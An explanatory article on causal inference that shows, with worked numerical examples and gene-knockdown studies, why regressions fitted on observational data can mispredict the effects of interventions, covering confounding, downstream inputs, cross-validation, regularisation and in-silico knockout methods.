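# Why regression models fitted on observational data can fail under interventions

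## What a fitted regression estimates and what an intervention changes

A regression model predicts the average value of an outcome from one or more inputs. Researchers often fit such models on observational data, which is recorded without anyone setting the inputs. They then use the fitted model to guess what would happen if someone did set them, for example if a doctor gave every patient the drug or a biologist switched off a gene. These actions are interventions, meaning outside actions that replace the process by which a variable normally gets its value. A model can predict very well on observational data and still be far off about an intervention, for several reasons that apply equally to a straight line fitted to twenty points and a neural network with millions of weights.

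In 2022, Joseph Replogle and colleagues published measurements of gene expression (how much RNA a cell makes from each gene) across millions of human cells. In most of these cells, they had used CRISPR interference to strongly lower the expression of one chosen gene, an intervention called a knockdown. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) uses the part of this dataset that comes from RPE1, a line of human retinal cells. It keeps ten highly expressed genes and treats one as the outcome and the other nine as inputs. The data include 11,485 control cells, in which no gene was knocked down. Suppose an analyst fits a regression on most of these control cells and finds that it predicts the outcome gene's expression well in the rest. A colleague then asks what happens to that expression when a knockdown lowers one of the nine inputs.

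Researchers do apply models fitted on unaltered cells to altered ones. In *Predicting cell-specific gene expression profile and knockout impact through deep learning*, He, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 80 percent of the control cells and tested it on the other 20 percent. They then applied a network trained only on control cells to 236,429 RPE1 cells with a knockdown. The inputs record which genes are active in a cell rather than how active they are, but the network is used in the same way as a regression fitted on control cells and applied to altered ones.

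### The regression function

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The regression function is

m(x) = E[Y | X = x],

the average outcome among units observed with input x. Here the units are cells. The average runs over cells that happened to have the value x, and no cell enters it because somebody put the value there.

Least squares picks the function g with the smallest mean squared error, E[(Y − g(X))²]. To see why this leads to m, take three cells with identical inputs and outcomes of 4, 6 and 8. The model has to give all three the same prediction. Predicting 6 costs 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 in squared error, predicting 7 costs 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, and no number beats the average. The same holds at every x, and the algebra fits on one line:

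E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − g(X))²].

The cross term drops out because Y − m(X) averages to zero at each x. The choice of g doesn't affect E[(Y − m(X))²], the scatter of outcomes around their average at each x, so the analyst can reduce the expected squared error only by bringing g closer to m. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the fit approaches m. If the analyst allows only straight lines, least squares finds the line closest to m, giving most weight to the most common input values.

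A good regression is the best possible predictor, provided that new data arise in the same way as the old. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) state in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that the conditional mean minimises squared error when there are no interventions, but may no longer do so when there are.

### Structural causal models and do(X = x)

To describe what the intervention changes, one needs an account of how the values arise in the first place. A structural causal model is a list of assignments, one for each variable, that give the recipe by which the variable gets its value from its direct causes and some random noise. Christiansen and colleagues work with a short one:

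H := ε_H

X := h₂(H, ε_X)

Y := f(X) + h₁(H, ε_Y)

The ε terms are independent noise, and H is unmeasured. The sign := denotes an assignment, which has a direction and cannot be rearranged like an ordinary equation. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a disease x that produces a symptom y through the equation y = βx + u. Algebra permits rewriting this as x = (y − u)/β, which a reader might take to mean that symptoms cause diseases.

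The model's diagram has three arrows, from H to X, from H to Y, and from X to Y. H is a confounder, a common cause of an input and the outcome. In a cell, it might be the stage of the cell cycle or an unmeasured protein that regulates both genes. The causal function f describes how the inputs produce the outcome, apart from all other influences.

The notation do(X = x) stands for an intervention that fixes X at x. It deletes the assignment for X, puts a constant in its place, and keeps the rest of the list:

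H := ε_H

X := x

Y := f(x) + h₁(H, ε_Y)

In the diagram, the arrow from H to X disappears and the other two stay. The average outcome in the altered system is E[Y | do(X = x)]. Work on gene perturbation also uses this notation. For instance, *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation* (2026) defines the prediction target as the distribution of expression under do(p), where p is a knockout. It measures the effect as the average profile of the perturbed cells minus that of matched control cells.

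If h₁(H, ε_Y) averages zero overall, then E[Y | do(X = x)] is f(x). The regression function is f(x) + E[h₁(H, ε_Y) | X = x], and the second term is the bias from confounding.

That term can be zero. Pearl works through a chain in which a background variable Z affects X, X affects Y, and all the noise terms are independent of one another. Writing U for the noise in Y,

E[Y | X = x] = E[f_Y(x, U) | X = x] = E[f_Y(x, U)] = E[Y | do(X = x)].

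In this system, the regression gives the exact answer to the causal question. The middle step holds because U is independent of X. The analyst has to assume this independence because U is not in the data.

The intervention do(X = x) leaves the other assignments unchanged, though the values they produce may well change. A gene that takes X as an input will respond to the new value, and so will any gene further downstream. This assumes that each assignment still holds when another is replaced. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption autonomy and note that it sometimes fails. Giving a treatment may change how patients behave or how they report their symptoms, and then the assignment for the outcome is no longer the same. In a knockdown experiment, a CRISPR guide that also silences a neighbouring gene would violate autonomy in a similar way. Wang and colleagues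 also point out that a structural model is written the same way as a set of regressions. However, a structural model also defines what happens when one of its equations is replaced.

### Hard interventions, shifts and knockdowns

A hard intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value. A shift intervention adds an amount a to a variable X but leaves its normal causes acting, so the assignment becomes X := h₂(H, ε_X) + a.

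Suppose X := 2H, and one cell has H = 2 and another has H = 3, so that X is 4 in the first and 6 in the second. Under do(X = 1), both cells have X = 1, and X no longer depends on H. After a shift of −3, the cells have X = 1 and X = 3, and H can still be determined exactly from X. Christiansen and colleagues therefore class interventions that make X independent of H as confounding-removing, and shifts as confounding-preserving.

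Shift and hard interventions also differ in how a change to one input affects another. Suppose a second input follows the assignment X₂ := 0.5·X₁ + noise. Shifting both inputs by −2 lowers X₂ by 3, with 2 coming from its own shift and 1 from the shift in X₁. If hard interventions set both inputs instead, X₂ stays at its set value regardless of X₁. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, warns that the formula for carrying shifts through a system does not in general work for hard interventions, which need a new formula derived after removing the causal links into the inputs being set.

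Real gene experiments fit these types only roughly. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives a perfect knockout as the example of a hard intervention. It classifies gene silencing as a soft intervention, which is any change to a variable's behaviour that keeps its causes connected, including a shift. A knockdown that removes four fifths of a gene's RNA leaves each cell with a fifth of what the gene's regulators would have produced, and that amount still varies from cell to cell, so writing the knockdown as do(X = 0) is an idealisation.

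### Environments and support

An environment is a setting with its own data distribution. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the control cells form one environment, and knockdowns of each of the ten measured genes form ten more, with 100 to 500 cells each. Hundreds of other environments come from knockdowns of unmeasured genes. In these, the expression of the measured genes can still change because an unmeasured cause has changed. In their model, the causal relations between the measured genes are the same in every environment, and only the noise terms can differ.

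The support is the set of input values that the data-generating distribution can produce. An intervention is support-extending if it produces input values outside the training support, as when a gene's expression ranges from 3 to 9 in control cells and a knockdown lowers it to 0.5. A finite sample covers only part of the support, so there may be gaps even inside the range. With several inputs, the support is a set of combinations of values. If two genes always rise and fall together, each may range from 3 to 9 without the pair (3, 9) ever occurring.

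### What held-out accuracy tests

In a random train-test split, the analyst shuffles the cells, fits the model on one part and measures its error on the other. Both parts come from the same distribution, so the held-out error estimates the observational risk, which is the mean squared error on new cells from that distribution. This check is useful because a model that has overfitted the noise in its training cells will have a high held-out error. Among models that have not overfitted, a lower error means a fit closer to m.

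It gives no information about f, as two invented systems show. In the driver system one gene drives the other:

X := 5 + N₁, Y := X + N₂.

In the shared-regulator system a hidden H drives both, and X does nothing to Y:

H := 5 + N₁, X := H, Y := H + N₂.

N₁ and N₂ are independent noise terms with mean zero and standard deviation 1. In cells without an intervention, Y equals X plus the same kind of noise in both systems. The two systems have the same joint distribution of X and Y and the same regression function, m(x) = x, so any model has the same expected held-out score in both. If an intervention sets X to 4, a value well inside the data, the average of Y becomes 4 in the driver system, as the regression predicts, but stays at 5 in the shared-regulator system. More control cells or a better data split would not distinguish the systems, because they differ only under intervention.

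Pearl points out that the laws of probability do not determine how a distribution would change if outside conditions changed. That information has to come from causal assumptions. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the assignment sign, arguing that one distribution alone cannot be used to test whether an equation describes a mechanism. Checking the residuals does not help, because least squares with an intercept makes them uncorrelated with the inputs by construction, even in the shared-regulator system. The noise terms in a structural model, by contrast, are real influences and may be correlated with the inputs.

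Observational data can sometimes refute a causal model. In Pearl's chain, for example, Z and Y must be independent among units with the same X, which an analyst can check. No such check can distinguish the two systems above, but data from cells in which somebody has changed X can. Holding out a whole environment, by training on control cells and testing on knockdown cells, is therefore a different kind of test from a random split, though the results of both are called test error.

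### Two meanings of extrapolation

Researchers use the word "extrapolation" for two different steps. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, reserve it for evaluating a function such as m at inputs outside the support. They use "causal extrapolation" for moving from observational data to the result of an unseen intervention, and they note that this mostly does not involve leaving the support.

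Either step can occur without the other. Setting X to 4 in the shared-regulator system involves only causal extrapolation, because thousands of control cells have values near 4, yet the prediction is still wrong. Pfister and Bühlmann mention an example of the other step alone, in which someone wants to apply the results of a randomised drug trial in adults to infants. Randomisation addresses the causal question, but the trial has no data at those ages. The two steps also need different remedies. The observed distribution does not determine m outside the support, so the guarantee that m is the best predictor does not apply there, and only a further assumption about the shape of the function can justify a prediction. Such an assumption does not correct for a hidden common cause.

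A knockdown usually requires both steps at once. When the model has many inputs, a prediction from control cells can go wrong in three ways. First, the fitted effect of a gene may be wrong even at expression levels common among control cells. Second, the knockdown may change several inputs together, so changing only one input in the model describes a state the real cell never reaches. Third, the new values may fall outside the range of the training data. It makes sense to examine the errors in this order, because a slope that is wrong within the data range is not a sound basis for extrapolating beyond it.

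## How hidden causes and downstream variables make accurate predictions causally wrong

Take the simplest case, in which one input affects the outcome along a straight line:

Y = bX + ξ.

Here b is the causal slope, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for everything else that affects Y, including any hidden causes. Writing every variable as a deviation from its average removes the intercept. With unlimited data, the least-squares slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Substituting bX + ξ for Y gives

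Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = b + Cov(X, ξ) / Var(X).

The fitted slope is the causal slope plus a bias, which is zero only if X is uncorrelated with ξ, everything else that affects Y. A confounder usually breaks this condition because it is part of ξ and also affects X.

Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, gives the version for several inputs, where b is a list of slopes:

fitted slopes = b + Σ_XX⁻¹ Σ_Xξ.

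The matrix Σ_XX holds the variances and covariances of the inputs, and Σ_Xξ holds the covariance of each input with ξ. Because the formula inverts Σ_XX, a hidden cause of the outcome that affects only one input can also bias the slopes of other inputs correlated with that input. *Causal Effect Estimation from Observational and Interventional Data Through Matrix Weighted Linear Estimators* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) expresses the bias in terms of the hidden causes. The bias disappears if the hidden causes affect only the inputs or only the outcome.

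### A fitted slope with the wrong sign

Suppose gene X represses gene Y, and a hidden regulator H raises the expression of both:

H := N_H, with variance 0.9

X := H + U, with Var(U) = 0.1

Y := −X + 3H + N, with Var(N) = 0.3

The noise terms N_H, U and N are independent and normally distributed. The causal slope is −1, and ξ is 3H + N. The variance of X is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and its covariance with ξ is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The fitted slope is therefore −1 + 2.7 = 1.7.

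Nine tenths of the variance in X comes from H. A control cell with X one unit above average therefore has, on average, H 0.9 units above average, which adds 2.7 to Y. X's repression of Y subtracts 1, leaving a net increase of 1.7. An analyst who looks only at control cells sees the two genes rise and fall together and may well conclude that X activates Y.

The regression fits well by the usual standards. Substituting for X gives Y = 2H − U + N, whose variance is 3.6 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 4. The regression accounts for 1.7² = 2.89 of this, so R² is 0.72 and the observational risk is 4 − 2.89 = 1.11. If the analyst had measured H, adding it to the regression would recover the slope of −1, as a later section on adjustment explains.

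### What happens to the risk when someone randomises X

Now suppose an experimenter sets X in each cell to a value drawn at random from the same normal distribution with variance 1. The input values look just as they did before, but X no longer has any connection to H. The error of the fitted function is

Y − 1.7X = −2.7X + 3H + N,

and its mean square is 7.29 + 8.1 + 0.3 = 15.69. The causal function predicts −X and has an error of 3H + N, so its risk is 8.4. Ignoring X and predicting the average of Y for every cell gives a risk of 9.4. In this experiment, a regression with an R² of 0.72 does much worse than no model at all.

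| Prediction for Y | Risk on control cells | Risk when X is randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted function, 1.7X | 1.11 | 15.69 |
| Causal function, −X | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Average of Y | 4 | 9.4 |

The causal function has the same risk in both settings because its error does not involve X. On control cells, that risk is more than seven times the regression's and exceeds the risk of predicting the average, so an analyst who compared the three on held-out control cells would rank the causal function last.

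Christiansen and colleagues split the risk in a way that shows where the change comes from. For a causal function f, any prediction function g and any intervention i on the inputs,

E_i[(Y − g(X))²] = E_i[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E_i[ξ(f(X) − g(X))],

where E_i is the average under the intervention. The first term measures how far the prediction function is from the causal function, at the input values that the intervention produces. The second is the size of the other influences on Y, which an intervention on X does not change. The third is nonzero only when those influences go along with X.

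For the fitted function on control cells, the three terms add up to a risk of 7.29 + 8.4 − 14.58 = 1.11. The third term lowers the risk because, under confounding, the regression's error in the effect of X cancels most of the influence of H. Randomising X makes it independent of ξ. Since ξ averages zero, the third term becomes zero and the risk rises to 7.29 + 8.4 = 15.69.

A shift intervention gives a different result because it leaves the link between H and X in place. Adding an amount a to every cell's X keeps the third term at −14.58 and raises the first to 7.29(1 + a²), so the fitted function's risk is 1.11 + 7.29a². For shifts smaller than 1, the standard deviation of X, this is below the causal function's 8.4. Yet if the experimenter adds 0.5, the fitted function predicts that Y will rise by 0.85 on average, when it falls by 0.5. A low prediction error in shifted cells therefore doesn't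 show that a model has the direction of the effect right.

Christiansen and colleagues show that, among linear functions, the causal one has the lowest worst-case risk when shifts can be arbitrarily large in every direction. A non-causal function can do better if the analyst knows the shifts will be small. Anchor regression, which a later section describes, uses this fact.

Janzing's lemma isolates the part of the error that comes from confounding. He assumes that Y is the sum of a part that depends on X and a linear combination of hidden causes, Zc, where Z is the list of hidden causes and c the list of their effects. He defines the interventional loss by drawing X from its observational distribution and then setting it by intervention. The lemma, in the notation used here, is

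interventional loss − observational loss = 2 Cov(g(X) − f(X), Zc).

The lemma as printed lacks the factor of 2 that comes from the cross terms in the squared error. In the example, g(X) − f(X) is 2.7X and Zc is 3H. Their covariance is 2.7 × 3 × 0.9 = 7.29, and doubling it gives 14.58, the difference between the two losses, 15.69 and 1.11. Both losses average over the same distribution of X, so input values outside the support don't cause the difference.

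The wrong slope accounts for only half of the gap. Replacing the fitted function with the causal one lowers the interventional risk by 7.29, from 15.69 to 8.4, which is the lowest any function of X can reach. The other 7.29, the difference between 8.4 and 1.11, arises because X is a rough measurement of H in control cells, and randomising X removes that information.

### Why more data and cross-validation do not help

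More control cells make the estimate more precise without moving it towards the causal slope of −1. In the example, the standard error of the slope is about 0.11 with 100 cells and about 0.01 with 10,000. A 95 percent confidence interval from the larger sample runs from roughly 1.68 to 1.72. This interval correctly describes the uncertainty about the regression slope, but reading it as a range for the causal slope would be badly misleading.

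As with the driver and shared-regulator systems earlier, even the complete distribution of X and Y would not settle the matter. In the running example it leaves the causal slope entirely open. Choose any number s and let

X := H, Y := sX + (1.7 − s)H + N,

where H has variance 1 and N has variance 1.11. The hidden part exactly offsets the choice of s, so these systems all produce the same data as the running example, although their causal slopes can be anything at all. For this reason, Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, estimate a range of causal effects compatible with the data, since a single number would hide uncertainty that no amount of observational data removes.

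Adding experimental cells to the same regression only partly corrects the slope. If half the cells come from the randomised experiment and half are controls, the pooled slope is the average of −1 and 1.7, or 0.35. With nine control cells for every experimental one, it is 1.43. Kladny and colleagues prove that the error of the pooled estimate does not vanish as the data grow if the ratio of observational to experimental data stays fixed. They instead estimate the slopes separately in each dataset and combine them with weights that remove the bias in the limit.

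Cross-validation is the standard way to choose how strongly to regularise a model by penalising large slopes. Ridge regression, for example, minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared slopes, so a larger λ pulls the slopes closer to zero. The analyst divides the data into parts, fits the model with several values of λ on all but one part, and keeps the value that best predicts the omitted part. With unlimited data, ridge regression gives a slope of 1.7/(1 + λ) in the running example. At λ = 1 the slope is 0.85, the observational risk rises from 1.11 to 1.83, and the interventional risk falls from 15.69 to 11.82. The two risks continue to move in opposite directions as λ increases, so λ = 0 performs best in cross-validation but worst in the experiment. Janzing therefore calls cross-validation "pointless" here.

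Cross-validation can favour models that have absorbed confounding, because every part of the data contains the same confounding (Nava, Bühlmann and Sigrist, 2026, *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting*). Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders*, measured the effect in a simulation with 400 units and 80 inputs, 30 of which shared a hidden cause with the outcome. In one setting, the causal error (the squared distance between fitted and true slopes, weighted by how much the inputs vary) averaged 35.5 for ordinary least squares and 35.4 for ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty. Choosing the ridge penalty using the true slopes, which are known only in a simulation, reduced the error to 2.25, so a useful penalty existed but cross-validation did not select it.

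### Variables downstream of the outcome

A regression can also be wrong without any common cause, because an input may be an effect of the outcome. Let Y have variance 1, and suppose it drives a second gene:

X₂ := Y + noise, with noise variance 0.1.

Regressing Y on X₂ gives a slope of 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 and an R² of 0.91. Setting X₂ does not change Y, so the causal slope is zero and the whole fitted slope is bias. If an experimenter randomises X₂ without changing its distribution, the regression's risk rises from 0.09 to 1.91, compared with a risk of 1 from ignoring X₂.

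In practice, an analyst may well include causes and effects of the outcome in the same regression, since both help to predict it. Suppose X₁ has variance 0.5 and

Y := X₁ + N, with Var(N) = 0.5,

while X₂ depends on Y as before. A regression on X₁ alone gives the correct slope of 1 but an R² of only 0.5. Adding X₂ raises R² to 0.92, and the slopes become 0.17 for X₁ and 0.83 for X₂. If someone set both genes, the true effects would be 1 and 0. An analyst who selects inputs by predictive accuracy will keep X₂ and end up with a large effect for the gene that has none and a small one for the gene that drives the outcome.

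The bias formula also covers this case. Christiansen and colleagues show how to rewrite such a system as one whose hidden common cause is the noise in Y. This noise affects Y directly and X₂ through Y, so X₂ is correlated with ξ but X₁ is not. Multiplying by the inverse matrix turns the covariance of 0.5 between X₂ and ξ into a bias of +0.83 in the coefficient of X₂ and −0.83 in that of X₁. The rewriting works for shifts of X₂, but not for every intervention in the original system.

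Janzing notes that the order of events in time can sometimes rule out reverse causation. Gene expression levels measured at a single moment provide no such order, so the analyst needs other knowledge about which gene regulates which.

### Regularising against confounding

If cross-validation regularises too weakly, a stronger penalty might bring the slopes closer to the causal ones. Janzing argues for this by comparing confounding with overfitting. In a small sample, even noise that is independent of the inputs correlates with them by chance, and this adds an error to the slopes of the same form as the error from confounding, Σ_XX⁻¹ Σ_Xξ. He then considers a model in which the inputs and ξ are random mixtures of the same ℓ independent hidden sources. With suitably matched distributions, the error from confounding has exactly the same distribution as the error from overfitting a sample of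 ℓ observations. Ridge regression and the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the slopes, should then help against confounding as they do against overfitting, even with unlimited data.

Janzing's algorithm, ConCorr, chooses the penalty by estimating how strong the confounding is. It first computes the ordinary least-squares slopes. In Janzing's model, the bias tends to lie in combinations of inputs that vary little, because the least-squares formula divides by their variance. The more the fitted slopes concentrate in these combinations, the higher ConCorr's estimate of the confounding. From this it estimates the length of the vector of causal slopes (the square root of the sum of their squares), then increases the penalty until the regularised slopes have that length.

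Janzing tested ConCorr on simulated data with 30 inputs, 30 hidden sources and 1,000 observations. He scored the slopes by relative squared error (defined in a later section), which is 0.5 when all slopes are set to zero. A run counted as a success if its error was at least 0.05 below both 0.5 and the error of ordinary least squares, and as a failure if its error was 0.05 above either of them. He also ran the methods on 50 observations without confounding, where overfitting was the only problem.

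| Method | Confounded data: successes | Confounded data: failures | Unconfounded data: successes | Unconfounded data: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConCorr with ridge | 69% | 8% | 63% | 11% |
| ConCorr with lasso | 55% | 13% | 61% | 16% |
| Cross-validated ridge | 8% | 56% | 65% | 21% |
| Cross-validated lasso | 15% | 54% | 72% | 15% |

The methods do about equally well without confounding, so ConCorr's advantage on the confounded data does not come from being a better regulariser in general. With 1,000 observations, there is little overfitting to correct, so cross-validation leaves the slopes close to those of least squares. The comparison favours ConCorr because the simulated confounders closely follow the model it is based on.

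The tests on real data are small. In one, a webcam image of nine pixels appeared on a laptop screen, and a sensor in front of the screen measured the brightness. A random voltage controlled two lights, one shining on the webcam and the other on the sensor. The voltage was therefore a confounder, which the experimenters could measure and then hide from the algorithm. ConCorr clearly improved on cross-validation in three of twelve cases and made none worse. In another three, there was no error to correct.

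The second test used data on the taste of red wines, with alcohol removed from the ingredients to create confounding. ConCorr reduced the relative squared error from about 0.8 to 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with lasso. The reference slopes come from a regression on all the ingredients. Janzing and an earlier co-author believed this regression to be almost unconfounded, but no experiment confirmed the slopes.

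Later work supports the advice only under certain conditions. In *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022) study ridge regression with many uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. With one input, their measure of confounding strength is the bias divided by the fitted slope. They prove that causal estimation needs a stronger penalty than prediction when this measure is positive. When it is negative, causal estimation needs a weaker penalty, because the causal slope is larger than the fitted one. At 1 or above, the best penalty is infinite, which sets every slope to zero whatever the data. In the running example the measure is 2.7/1.7 = 1.59, and zero is the best ridge estimate because ridge regression can shrink the fitted slope of 1.7 towards zero but can't make it negative to reach the causal slope of −1.

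Confounding strength is also difficult to estimate. *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength* (Rendsburg, Vankadara et al., 2022) shows that the estimator used in ConCorr generally converges to the wrong value when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of observations, and derives a corrected version. Janzing points out that the estimate depends on whether the analyst rescales the inputs to equal variance. For uncorrelated inputs, rescaling would make the method fail, because no combination of inputs would vary less than any other.

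A more basic problem is that confounding may not have the structure Janzing assumes. Nava and colleagues consider a few hidden causes that each affect many inputs, as a regulator of hundreds of genes would. Such causes make the affected inputs vary together, so the bias lies in the combinations of inputs that vary most. Ridge regression shrinks the slopes along these combinations least. With a penalty of 1, it keeps 91 percent of the slope along a combination with variance 10, but only 9 percent along one with variance 0.1. It would therefore remove much of the causal signal in the low-variance combinations before it removed the confounding. Nava and colleagues instead change the loss function so that the model learns the high-variance combinations more slowly, and they stop training before the model fits the confounding.

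### A bound that holds for random confounders

Janzing also proves a bound for models that need not be linear. Suppose ℓ hidden sources affect X in any way whatever, and affect Y through a linear combination with total variance V. The crucial assumption is that nature picks the direction of this combination at random, without regard to how the sources affect X. With the missing factor 2 restored, the bound is

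interventional loss ≤ observational loss + 2D √(kV(d + 1)/ℓ).

D is an upper limit on the root-mean-square difference between the prediction function and the causal function. The number d, which Janzing calls the correlation dimension, is the number of independent patterns of correlation with the hidden sources that the class of prediction functions can produce. For linear functions of nine genes, it is at most nine. The number k can be anything above 1. A larger k loosens the bound but raises the probability that it holds, which is 1 − exp((d + 1)(1 − k + ln k)/2).

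Suppose D = 2.7 and V = 8.1, as in the running example, but the hidden influence comes from 1,000 sources and the model is linear in nine genes. With k = 3, the gap between the two losses is at most 2.7 with a probability of about 99 percent. A model with only nine slopes can hardly match a random combination of 1,000 sources, so the hidden influence acts almost like noise.

The bound is uninformative when there is a single hidden cause, because there is no direction left to choose at random and the expression under the root is always larger than V. In that case, the variances alone limit the gap to 2D√V = 15.4, and the actual gap is 14.58. The bound is just as uninformative when there are as many sources as inputs and each input is one of the sources. Least squares then estimates the sum of the causal slopes and the hidden effects, however large the hidden effects are.

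The random direction is a strong assumption for gene expression, where a regulator may act on a set of genes because they work together. An analyst cannot calculate the bound from data, since D, d and ℓ involve unobserved quantities, and Janzing expects it to provide mainly qualitative insight. He describes his model of confounding as "hand-tuned" and asks readers who quote the claim that regularisation tempers confounding to include its assumptions. He worries that people will use his results to justify calling a heavily regularised model causal.

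## Setting one input to zero is not the same as knocking it down

Analysts often use a fitted regression to simulate a gene knockout, called an "in silico" knockout. They fit the outcome on many genes, then set one gene's measured value in a cell to zero and leave the others unchanged. They take the change in the prediction as their estimate of the knockout's effect. This estimate can be badly wrong even with no confounding and every slope correct, because lowering one gene's expression in a real cell also changes the expression of the genes it regulates.

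Suppose gene X₁ activates gene X₂, and both activate the outcome:

X₁ := 5 + N₁

X₂ := 2·X₁ + N₂

Y := X₁ + 3·X₂ + N

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for N₁, 0.2 for N₂ and 1 for N. With enough cells, a regression of Y on both genes recovers the slopes 1 and 3. Lowering only the X₁ input by 1 in this regression lowers the prediction by 1. In the cell, lowering X₁ by 1 also lowers X₂ by 2, which lowers Y by another 6, so Y falls by 7 in total.

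A regression of Y on X₁ alone does give −7. Substituting for X₂ turns the last assignment into Y = 7·X₁ + 3·N₂ + N, where the slope is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 and X₁ is independent of both noise terms. This regression predicts slightly worse, with a mean squared error of 1.36 instead of 1, so choosing by held-out accuracy would again select the wrong model for the knockdown.

The 7 is the total effect of X₁, which counts every path from X₁ to Y, and the 1 is its direct effect. *Enhancing Causal Effect Estimation with Diffusion-Generated Data* (2025) defines the direct effect as the change in the outcome when the variables in between keep the values they would have had anyway, as in the edited cell. Ranking genes by total effects instead of regression slopes can also change which gene looks most important. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008) gives an example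 in which a variable moves to the top of the ranking after this change.

An experimenter who plans to knock down X₁ and let the cell respond needs the total effect of X₁ on Y. One who also holds X₂ steady, for instance by supplying it from an added gene copy that X₁ does not regulate, needs the direct effect. The direct effect also shows whether X₁ acts on Y by any route other than X₂.

### Edited inputs that match no real cell

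If we take a control cell with X₁ = 6.5 and X₂ = 13 and change only X₁ to 4, the edited pair is (4, 13). Each value is ordinary on its own, since 4 is one standard deviation below the average of X₁ and 13 is about one and a half above the average of X₂. But in cells with X₁ = 4, X₂ averages 8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so 13 is 25 standard deviations away. No dataset would contain such a cell, and a flexible model could predict almost anything for it. A real knockdown of X₁ to 4 would also lower X₂ to about 8, and there are plenty of control cells near (4, 8).

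Even a correctly specified linear model estimates the direct effect of X₁ imprecisely, because the two genes vary together so closely that the data contain little information about what happens when X₁ changes and X₂ stays fixed. With 100 cells, the standard error of the direct effect is about 1.0, as large as the effect itself. The standard error of the total effect, estimated by regressing on X₁ alone, is about 0.12.

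### When holding the other inputs fixed is correct

Mueller, Reshef and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Optimal Interventions*, study this edit as a "covariate-fixing intervention", which sets chosen inputs to constants and leaves all others at their observed values. They assume no hidden confounding, that the outcome does not cause any input, and that the function from inputs to outcome stays the same under intervention. In one of their examples, an author wants to make an article more positive. Adding cheerful adjectives also makes the article longer, but replacing gloomy words with cheerful ones keeps the word count the same, so only replacing words matches the edit.

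They also prove when the edit gives the same average change in the outcome as a real do-operation. Every direct cause of the outcome must either be one of the inputs being set or not be downstream of any of them. In the example, this condition holds for setting X₂, where both calculations give −3 per unit. It fails for X₁ because X₂ is a direct cause of Y and is downstream of X₁.

A second theorem shows that the best covariate-fixing intervention always meets the condition if no direct cause of the outcome is downstream of another and the function is known exactly. The example violates this theorem's requirement about direct causes too. Suppose the aim is to lower Y by changing one gene by at most one standard deviation. The edit predicts a fall of about 6 from lowering X₂ and only 1 from lowering X₁, so it selects X₂, but lowering X₁ would actually reduce Y by 7.

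Mueller and colleagues tested their method on yeast data that Kemmeren and colleagues published in 2014. They trained a Gaussian process, a model that estimates its own uncertainty, on 161 samples without a knockout, using ten transcription factors (proteins that regulate other genes) as inputs. For each of 16 metabolic genes, they looked for the single knockout that would most reduce the gene's expression, and they recommended it only if the model gave at least a 95 percent probability of a reduction. The method picked the best or nearly the best knockout for three genes, according to the experiments, and a slightly harmful one for a fourth. It recommended nothing for the other twelve. Two kinds of linear regression found an effective knockout for only one gene and in some cases chose one that raised the gene's expression.

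The cautious approach has a good record here, but that record rests on only four recommendations. The ten factors were also favourable, because Mueller and colleagues had used the knockout data to choose factors whose knocked-out levels were close to values in the training samples. The result also doesn't show that holding the other genes fixed is harmless. One of the losing methods regressed the target on each factor separately, which holds nothing fixed, and it did poorly too.

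### Propagating the change through an estimated network

A more direct remedy is to model how the other genes respond to the knockdown. Kamimoto, Stringa and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting cell identity via network inference and in silico gene perturbation*, do this with CellOracle, a program that needs data only from unperturbed cells. It first lists the transcription factors that could regulate each gene by searching the accessible DNA near the gene for sequences that each factor binds. This sets the direction of every regulatory link, from factor to gene, without using expression data. Within each cluster of similar cells, the program then fits a ridge regression that predicts each gene's expression from its candidate regulators, and discards weak links.

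To simulate a knockout, CellOracle starts with a list of changes that is zero for every gene except the target. It multiplies the list by the fitted slopes to get the changes in the genes that the target regulates, resets the target to its imposed value, and repeats. In the example, the first round gives −2 for X₂ and −1 for Y, the same answer as the simple edit. The second round includes the effect of X₂'s change on Y and gives −7 for Y.

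By default the program runs three rounds, so it misses any path with more than three arrows. Kamimoto and colleagues avoid more rounds because the extra rounds "might lead to unexpected behaviour". Between rounds the program resets any negative expression level to zero, and it doesn't allow a starting change that would take the target outside the range of the data. The researchers use the result only to estimate the direction in which a cell's identity would shift, not to predict expression levels. In mouse blood development, 85 percent of the thirty factors the program ranked highest were already known regulators. It missed a known loss of red blood cell precursors after one knockout, probably because the method does not model cell division.

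Propagation is only as accurate as the slopes it uses. The DNA evidence shows which way an arrow would point if it exists, but it does not remove confounding. Each round of propagation carries any bias in the slopes into the next.

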